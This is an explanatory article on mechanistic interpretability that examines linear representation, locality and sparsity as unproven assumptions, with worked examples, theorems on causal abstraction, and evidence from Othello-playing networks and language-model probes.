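# Linear representation, locality and sparsity as unproven assumptions in mechanistic interpretability

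## What interpretability researchers assume about networks, and why

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes it as reverse engineering the learned weights into algorithms a person can follow, and compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program. Most of the field's methods assume that the internal variables they look for are directions in a space of numbers, that these variables sit in identifiable parts of the network, and that each matters on only a few inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven", though they have shaped its methods.

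*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to decompose networks completely, now works more on safety problems it can affect within 6 to 18 months. Much of that work still consists of inspecting a model's internal numbers, so it matters how those numbers represent information.

### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function computed in a series of steps called layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list, for one input at one position, is the activation vector. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction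 in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, scores the network's errors with a function called the loss, and changes the weights by small steps that reduce it. This is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule contains no term that rewards tidy internal organisation. Any such organisation in a trained network comes from how the rule interacts with the data and the architecture.

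Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer holds an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each of the two computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write this as

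$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of everything the earlier components have added. An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other positions are to the current one and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP block works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. After the last layer one more linear map, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

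### Features, circuits and the experiments on them

A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to encode and use internally. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they raised the feature's activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. This is an example of steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does.

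A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one task. One task that has become a standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, to a group of interacting attention heads.

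A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property from activation vectors. Nanda and colleagues applied probes to a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Both kinds of probe used the same activations, so whether the representation appeared linear depended on which property the researchers tested for.

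Ablation removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero, and measures how far performance falls. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the component produces on another input. For the sentence about Mary and John, an experimenter would run the model again with the names swapped, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the prediction changes from "Mary" to "John".

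These experiments support conclusions of different strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a successful probe shows that information is available at some point in the network, but not that the network uses it. An ablation or a patch shows that a component affects behaviour, but different accounts of what the component does can predict the same effect. Later components can also partly compensate for an ablated head, so the measured effect may be small even if the head normally contributes to the behaviour.

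### The assumptions

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They want it to include an account of the "core and often implicit assumptions" behind interpretability research, of which they name four.

Linear representability is the assumption that features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space. In the classic example, the word vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed vector for the change from male to female. The assumption is about how the network represents information, and it does not require the network as a whole to be a linear function. The blogger beren, who argues informally for linearity in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, acknowledges in a footnote that a fully linear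 network would just be a linear regression that takes a lot of compute.

Locality is the assumption that features and circuits can be located in particular subsets of a model's components, such as a few attention heads or the MLP blocks of certain layers.

Sparsity, as Simon and colleagues use the term, means that each feature or circuit is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs. Of the term's other uses in the field, the closest is that few features are active at once. If a network has 10,000 features and each is active on one input in a thousand, then on average about ten are active per input. The fraction depends on the set of inputs. For example, a feature for legal language is rarely active in general web text but constantly active in court rulings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly describes mechanistic explanations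 in general as holding only relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

Compositionality, the last item on the list, is the assumption that complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular parts.

This list is not standard. Barez and colleagues also name four core hypotheses, but only linear representation appears on both lists. Their other three are superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions), a model's privileged access to its own computations, and the convergence of different models on similar representations. The basic unit is also in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that individual neurons are interpretable units after all. The last layer of one image-recognition network had looked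 hopelessly mixed, but Cammarata reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of its neurons easy to interpret. A neuron is also a direction, so the essay is compatible with linear representation and disputes only which directions matter.

### Why assume anything

Researchers need some such assumptions because a network has too many possible inputs to be understood just by recording what it does. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* points out that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can understand a function on a high-dimensional space by going through it point by point. Programmers who reverse engineer software face the same difficulty, but they can overcome it because a program's memory divides into variables that they can reason about separately. Olah concludes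 that activations must also break into pieces that a person can understand one at a time.

An activation vector has no marked divisions, however, and without some restriction researchers could divide it in far too many ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this precise for a method called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, with named intermediate variables, and looks for a map from the network's activations to those variables. The researcher then tests the map by swapping the supposed value of a variable between two inputs and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different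 activations and that the activations can give rise to every possible output.

Their experiments support this. With a flexible enough map, untrained language models with random weights scored 100 per cent as implementations of an algorithm for indirect object identification. A perfect score with such a flexible map is therefore not evidence that a model implements the algorithm. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem, but the conclusion then depends on a good reason for the restriction, and the proof doesn't include one. However, the researchers needed less complicated maps to reach a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that training produces simpler structure.

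Each assumption also makes the search more practical. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so under linear representability a feature at a given layer can be described by 768 numbers, which a researcher can estimate from a modest set of labelled examples. The model's 144 attention heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different subsets, too many to test. But if a behaviour depends on a handful of heads that act more or less separately, ablating each head in turn should find most of them. If an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions drawn from a dictionary of 10,000, there are only 768 equations for 10,000 unknown weights, and infinitely many combinations usually give the same vector. Assuming sparsity narrows the choice by favouring combinations with few non-zero weights.

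### Which methods rest on which assumptions

The table lists what must be true for the usual interpretation of each method's results to be correct. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

| Method | Linear representability | Locality | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Only in the choice of a layer | No |
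| Steering | Yes | Only in the choice of a layer | No |
| Ablation and patching of whole components | No | Yes | No |
| Circuit discovery among heads and MLP blocks | No | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Only in the choice of a layer | Yes |
| Circuit discovery among SAE features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns are separate because the assumptions are logically independent. If forty heads across a dozen layers each add a small amount along the same direction of the residual stream, a probe late in the network will detect the feature easily, but ablating any one head will barely change it. That feature is linear but not local. A feature can also be local but not linear. One of the counterexamples Lee and colleagues list is the days of the week, which two language models represent as points around a circle in their middle layers. The circle can be located, but it takes two dimensions,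 and the days lose their cyclic order along any single line. Sparsity is independent of both properties. In a model that mostly processes English, a direction for "this text is in English" would be linear but not sparse, because it would be active almost all the time.

Methods that combine assumptions are harder to check, because a failure does not show which assumption was wrong and an apparent success can mislead. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a case from 2024 in which Makelov and colleagues patched a single direction instead of a whole component, which relies on both linearity and locality. Patching the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it did too, so the effect, though real, did not single out the feature's direction.

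Lin and Liu find that researchers seldom state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, activation patching supports a claim about a circuit only if the patched components account for all the causal pathways and the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu checked the main text of ten papers. None had a section on such assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. They chose those papers deliberately, so the numbers do not measure the whole field. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one.

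### A claim, a choice of method, a theorem

Interpretability papers use the sentence "features are linear" in at least three ways. It can be a claim about trained networks that experiments can support or refute. It can be a methodological choice to use linear tools, because they need little compute and because more flexible tools can give positive results even when the claim being tested is false. Or it can be the conclusion of a proof, true wherever the premises hold. Lee and colleagues sorted papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis by how they use it. Four support it with theoretical analysis, and seventeen report evidence for it or counterexamples. Almost forty adopt it as a methodological assumption to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

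Each use of the linearity assumption has its own standard of evidence, and researchers go wrong when they count support for one use as support for another. The best-known theoretical results, by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, concern the vector that goes directly into the unembedding. Lee and colleagues point out that these results guarantee nothing about the middle layers, where much of the probing and steering takes place. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues from architecture that linear directions are necessary in models whose components communicate through linear maps, but this result also depends on its premise.

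Inferring a network's structure from what a method finds is just as risky. Researchers with mostly linear tools will mostly find linear structure, and beren acknowledges that the post's argument could fail for this reason, since the strongly nonlinear parts of a network may go unnoticed. The problem is sharper for sparsity, because training a sparse autoencoder favours descriptions in which few directions are active, so its output is sparse partly because of the experimenter's choices. When researchers test locality by ablating heads and layers, they rely on units that an engineer wrote into the code, and the computations a network learns need not divide along the same lines.

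Linear representation can also be true by definition, if a feature is defined as a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. Olah considers this definition but prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. That leaves their geometry open but gives no way to recognise one. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems, and a proof that features are linear would need one.

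## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

Researchers attach the name "linear representation hypothesis" to several different claims. Lee and colleagues found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They trace the growth to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, whose claim was that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write that paper's version as

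$$h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $W_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present in the current input, and $b$ is a constant vector. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, $x_i$ would be large for text about the bridge and zero for most other text, while $W_i$ would be the same for every input.

### All features or some features

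Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, because finding many linear features does not show that the network uses nothing else.

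Smith also distinguishes linearity from monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. For example, a network could store a loop counter along one direction, but nobody would understand that direction without knowing the procedure that uses it. If the strong version and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. Smith doubts this, since a chess network might move knights correctly through a collection of heuristics, with no feature for the rule for how knights move.

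A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including the circular representation of the days of the week. Whether these count as counterexamples depends on what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 note by Olah and Jermyn in which a feature is linear if it can be added and scaled, however many dimensions it takes up, so a feature that needs a plane can still be linear.

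The weak version, that some features are linear, has the opposite problem. One linear feature makes it true, and no counterexample can make it false, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of those features. Evidence about one feature also doesn't carry over to another, even if they share a name. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" means turning "king" into "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

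### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes three notions of linear representation for concepts with two values, such as male and female, that can change in a model's output while everything else stays the same. In the subspace notion, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points in the same direction as the difference between those for "woman" and "man". In the measurement notion, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention notion, adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

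To relate these notions, Park and colleagues use the last step of a language model, where there are two kinds of vector. The text so far, $x$, has a context vector $\lambda(x)$, and each possible next word $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The score of a word is the dot product of the two, and the probabilities follow from the scores:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right)$$

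A made-up two-dimensional example shows how these notions are related. Suppose the context vector is $(-1, 3)$ and the vocabulary has four words.

| Word | Word vector | Score | Score after adding 2 × (1, −1) to the context | Score after adding 2 × (1, 0) to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| king | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

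The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both $(1, 0)$, so gender is linear in the subspace sense. The step from commoner to royal is $(1, 1)$ for both sexes.

Measurement follows by algebra. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the difference between their scores, which is the dot product of the context vector with $(1, 0)$, or −1. If the next word is one of these two, the model therefore gives "queen" a probability of about 27 per cent. "Woman" against "man" gives the same number. Park and colleagues prove the general result, in which the differences need only be parallel, not equal:

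$$\mathrm{logit}\, P\big(Y(1) \mid Y \in \{Y(0), Y(1)\}, \lambda\big) = \alpha\, \lambda^\top \bar\gamma_W$$

$Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the two words of a pair, $\bar\gamma_W$ is the shared direction for the concept $W$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair.

Intervening on gender requires a different vector from the one used to read it. A vector that changes only gender must have a zero dot product with the royalty direction, as $(1, -1)$ does. Adding $(1, -1)$ reverses the preference between "king" and "queen" and leaves the lead of "king" over "man" at 2. The last column of the table shows the effect of instead adding $(1, 0)$, the direction used to read gender. This also makes "queen" more likely than "king", but it raises the lead of "king" over "man" from 2 to 4, which multiplies the odds of royalty by more than seven.

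Park and colleagues prove that such a steering vector does not change any concept that is causally separable from the target. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English/French and English/Russian are not.

### The causal inner product

In the example, gender and royalty are separable, but their directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues explain why this angle means little. Training depends on the vectors only through the scores. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$ can change the angles but leaves all the scores the same. The training objective therefore does not determine one correct way to measure angles.

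They propose to measure them with a causal inner product, $\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top M v$, where the matrix $M$ makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. For the four words above,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

works. It gives $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ an inner product of zero. Multiplying the reading direction $(1, 0)$ by $M$ also gives $(1, -1)$, the steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, so a single matrix links all three notions.

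*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same result as a change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In suitable coordinates, the four words sit at the corners of a square, with "man" at $(0, 0)$, "woman" at $(1, 0)$, "king" at $(0, 1)$ and "queen" at $(1, 1)$. Reading and steering gender then use the same direction. A change of coordinates like this keeps parallel differences parallel, but it can alter angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem from 2024, which shows that under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

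Nobody can list every concept in a real vocabulary to find $M$, so Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. They then use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors in place of $M$. For the four words, this inverse is exactly $4M$, and the factor of four doesn't change any angles. They estimate a concept's direction by averaging the differences over many word pairs, using the formula in their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*.

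Park and colleagues reported that separable concepts in a real model were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, and Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the covariance can make concept vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not separable. This criticism does not undermine the theorems, but the observed near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the matrix reflects meaning.

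The definition also covers few concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that it needs pairs of single tokens, which a concept such as truthfulness does not have. The paper also notes that one pair may differ in several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to features with no natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

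### Stored as a direction or readable by a linear probe

The formula with $W_i$ describes how a network stores features, but it does not guarantee that a linear function can recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions and find a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve.

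Three features in a two-dimensional space can be stored linearly even though no linear function can read them exactly. Suppose their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and at most one feature is active at a time. A linear function that ignores the second and third features must give zero along both of their directions. Those two directions span the plane, so the function gives zero for the first feature too. A simple nonlinear function can read the first feature by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing negative results with zero. This removes the other two features because the dot product is −0.5 times the strength of whichever one is active.

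*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also separates the two requirements. It formalises storage as $f(x) = A z(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the representation, the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries, all positive. It treats accessibility as an additional condition. The paper also proves a form of uniqueness. If the features occur in enough combinations, any dictionary that is efficient in both its size and the number of features it needs per input is either the same as the original or uses at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

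A linear probe's success at predicting a concept does not show that the model stores the concept in the form the probe reads. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely partly on language. A linear probe may also fail even though the information is present, because only a nonlinear decoder can extract it. Lee and colleagues cite work by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

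### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose to ask it about one model $M$, one location $l$ in the network, one feature $f$ and one distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ at a time. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

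where $\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)$ is the activation vector, $y_f(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell_f$ measures the error of the reading, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error that the researcher will accept. In plain terms, a linear probe must work well enough on inputs of a stated kind.

The definition of linear representation should specify the data used to test it, because results vary with the data. GloVe word vectors reached 75 per cent accuracy on one test of analogies such as king–queen, but below 30 per cent on a larger and more varied test.

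The definition separates forming a representation from using it. The inequality concerns only formation, the step from input to activations, which is all that a probe can test. To show that the model uses the representation, a researcher must also change the feature's value in the activations and observe the corresponding change in the output.

The proposal makes individual claims refutable but makes the hypothesis much less general. Evidence of linearity for one combination of model, layer, feature and data does not establish it for another. The questions Lee and colleagues leave open include why some combinations are linear and others are not.

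### Which representations count as the same

Yao and colleagues argue that even with all four of these fixed, researchers must also state which changes to a representation they regard as mere changes of description. This is because a claim about a representation should not depend on arbitrary details of how someone writes it down. In mathematics, a collection of such transformations is called a group, and its effect on the vectors is a group action.

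Suppose a change of units multiplies the first coordinate of every activation by ten. A steering vector's first coordinate must then be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, while a probe's weight on that coordinate must be divided by ten to give the same reading. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, and researchers often compare them or use one as the other. But they transform in opposite ways, and converting one into the other requires a choice of inner product. That is why $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ differed in the example with four words.

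Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify the group $G$ of transformations that count as changes of description, the kind of object they are studying (such as a displacement, a probe or a plane), the procedure $F$ that produces it, and the property $P$ they claim it has. If a transformation from $G$ is applied to the activations, $F$ must produce the same object, transformed in the matching way, and $P$ must hold of the new object exactly when it held of the old one. A larger group makes a claim stronger but leaves fewer properties to claim. If $G$ contains every invertible linear map and shift, one can still say that some vectors lie in one plane, but not that two of them are at right angles. Claims about angles and cosine similarities require a group that contains only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling, and claims about lengths also require excluding the rescaling.

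An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose changes the angles between keys without affecting any output, so those angles are not a property of the function that the network computes. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. They dispute that the geometry explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it works. The transformation does not change the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

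Another case is a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. The researchers subtracted the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. They used the resulting vector at its full length to steer the model, then rescaled it to unit length and removed that direction from the activations. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length, so together they do not straightforwardly support one claim about "the refusal direction".

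Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one definite set of weights, whose angles are facts about that network. But a researcher who wants to generalise beyond that network must show that the same geometry appears in other training runs. If it does, the explanation has to lie in training, because the function the network computes does not determine the geometry.

### Fillers and roles

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) raises a different objection to the standard picture. If an activation is just the sum of one vector for each concept present, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same activation, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Yet a small network can learn to reverse such sequences, so it must store the order somehow.

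Their alternative, an older idea called tensor product representations, gives each item a filler vector $f$ and each position or grammatical slot a role vector $r$, and combines the two by multiplication before adding:

$$h = \sum_{i} f_i \otimes r_i$$

The product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. With two roles, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the first filler goes in one column and the second in the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the filler for any role.

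Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by one linear layer, to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the hidden state with the fitted reconstruction, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in three embedding models, and over 60 per cent in three large language models.

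They also derive several standard findings from it. Changing the subject of a sentence shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the object is, which explains analogies between vectors. Recovering a filler is a linear operation, which explains why probes work. When they used the formula to build activation patches for a 13-billion-parameter language model, the effects correlated at 0.9998 with those of ordinary patches. But they supplied the fillers and roles themselves, and every sentence had the same form, so the results do not show that the formula holds for ordinary text.

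The account challenges the idea of a dictionary of unrelated features more than it challenges linearity. Each pair, such as "actor as subject", is still a vector that the network adds to the others, so the formula at the start of this section holds if the features are pairs. But the account also predicts how these vectors are related. For 77 occupations that can each be subject or object, a plain dictionary needs 154 separate directions, whereas Zhang and McCoy's account needs 77 fillers and two roles. Their formula can therefore predict the vector for an unseen pair, and it did so in an exploratory test.

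### What happens without the restriction to linear maps

All these definitions restrict how a network may encode a variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any such restriction, a map can match any network to any algorithm. Their map $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own entries. In indirect object identification, for example, a variable might record whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. To swap its value, a researcher copies the variable's entries from one sentence's list into another's and converts the result back to activations with $\phi^{-1}$. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

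The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
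5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, starting with the activations that arise before any swap in that layer. There are countably many of these activations but uncountably many real numbers, so $\phi$ can give each activation a different value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire input, and therefore determines the value that the algorithm's variable should have, whether or not the network ever computed it.

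A swap produces a list that mixes serial numbers from different inputs. If the list matches one already in use, the answer is already correct. Otherwise, we can choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The mixed list identifies the inputs involved, and so determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. By the third condition, some activation vectors make the network give that answer. There are uncountably many of them, so an unused one is always available. Defining $\phi^{-1}$ to send the list to an unused one makes every swap give the right result.

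The map therefore contains the algorithm as an enormous lookup table, and the network contributes little more than a way to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that training could find such a map, or that a trained map would work on new inputs.

One yes-or-no task in their experiments was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or different in both. Even on small networks with random weights, the most flexible maps could be trained to over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on this task. In trained networks, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference vanished with nonlinear maps, so the drop need not mean that the variables had disappeared. However, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50 per cent with every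 map, probably because even the nonlinear maps were not flexible enough.

Scores on untrained language models were perfect at every size tested, including two sizes that never learn indirect object identification, so the fifth condition is unnecessary in practice. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

The proof does not work for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so they cannot assign arbitrary serial numbers or send each mixed list to a chosen place. A high score is therefore harder to get with a linear map, and more informative. This does not show that networks encode their variables linearly, because a restriction that helps avoid trivial results can also exclude the encoding a network uses. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the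 task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

One result seems to favour linearity. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. They advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though there is no agreed rule for doing so.

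The test with new names partly avoids this choice. A lookup table fails on inputs it does not contain, so requiring the map to work on new kinds of input rules out the trivial solutions without assuming that the encoding is linear.

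## Evidence for and against linear representation in trained models

The oldest evidence for linear representation comes from analogies such as king–queen, which Mikolov and colleagues found among a network's word vectors in 2013. Researchers test such regularities with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They compute $v(b) - v(a) + v(c)$ and take as the answer the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. Lee and colleagues recount that the accuracy of the 2014 GloVe vectors on this test fell from 75 per cent to under 30 on a larger collection of analogies, BATS. The test is strict because the right word's vector must be closer than that of any other word in the vocabulary. Even if the step between the two words of each pair is roughly constant, the test can miss the right word when many others lie near the target. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a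 relation is nonlinear, but it does mean that for most of the analogies in BATS, the step was not constant enough to predict the answer.

In language models, too, researchers have found linear structure for some relations but not others. In the final layer of Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for gender, plurals, translation and capital cities, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map can take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues link this difference to how often the words occur together in the training data.

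### A network trained on Othello

One of the best-known results in favour of linear representation was first reported as evidence against it. Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board, in which each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the earlier moves, without giving it the board. Nonlinear probes could recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

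Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using different labels. Linear probes for black and white had never exceeded 75 per cent accuracy. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 91 per cent in the first layer and up to 99.6 per cent in later layers. On a network with random weights, linear probes reached at most 37 per cent.

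The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and white otherwise. No linear function of these two yes-or-no facts can compute this, so a linear probe for colour will fail even if the network stores both facts as directions. The scores fit this explanation. On average, about half of the squares are empty, because the game starts with four discs and each move adds one. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75 per cent, which is where the probes for black and white levelled off.

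Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used these directions. In each of 1,000 unfinished games, they changed the residual stream by adding a vector meant to switch the owner of one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the vector and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated method did slightly worse, with an average of 0.12.

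The new labels also correctly predicted which vectors would change the network's moves, so changing them after a failed test did more than save the hypothesis from refutation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical probe accuracies, and success even with a one-layer network. The board directions are not the whole mechanism, though, because from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it had the complete board.

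### Probes and steering in language models

Linear probes have had similar success on ordinary language models. Among the studies that Lee and colleagues list, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a direction for whether a statement is true. Work from 2025 extends these results to political leaning in three 7-billion-parameter models, and to six properties, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

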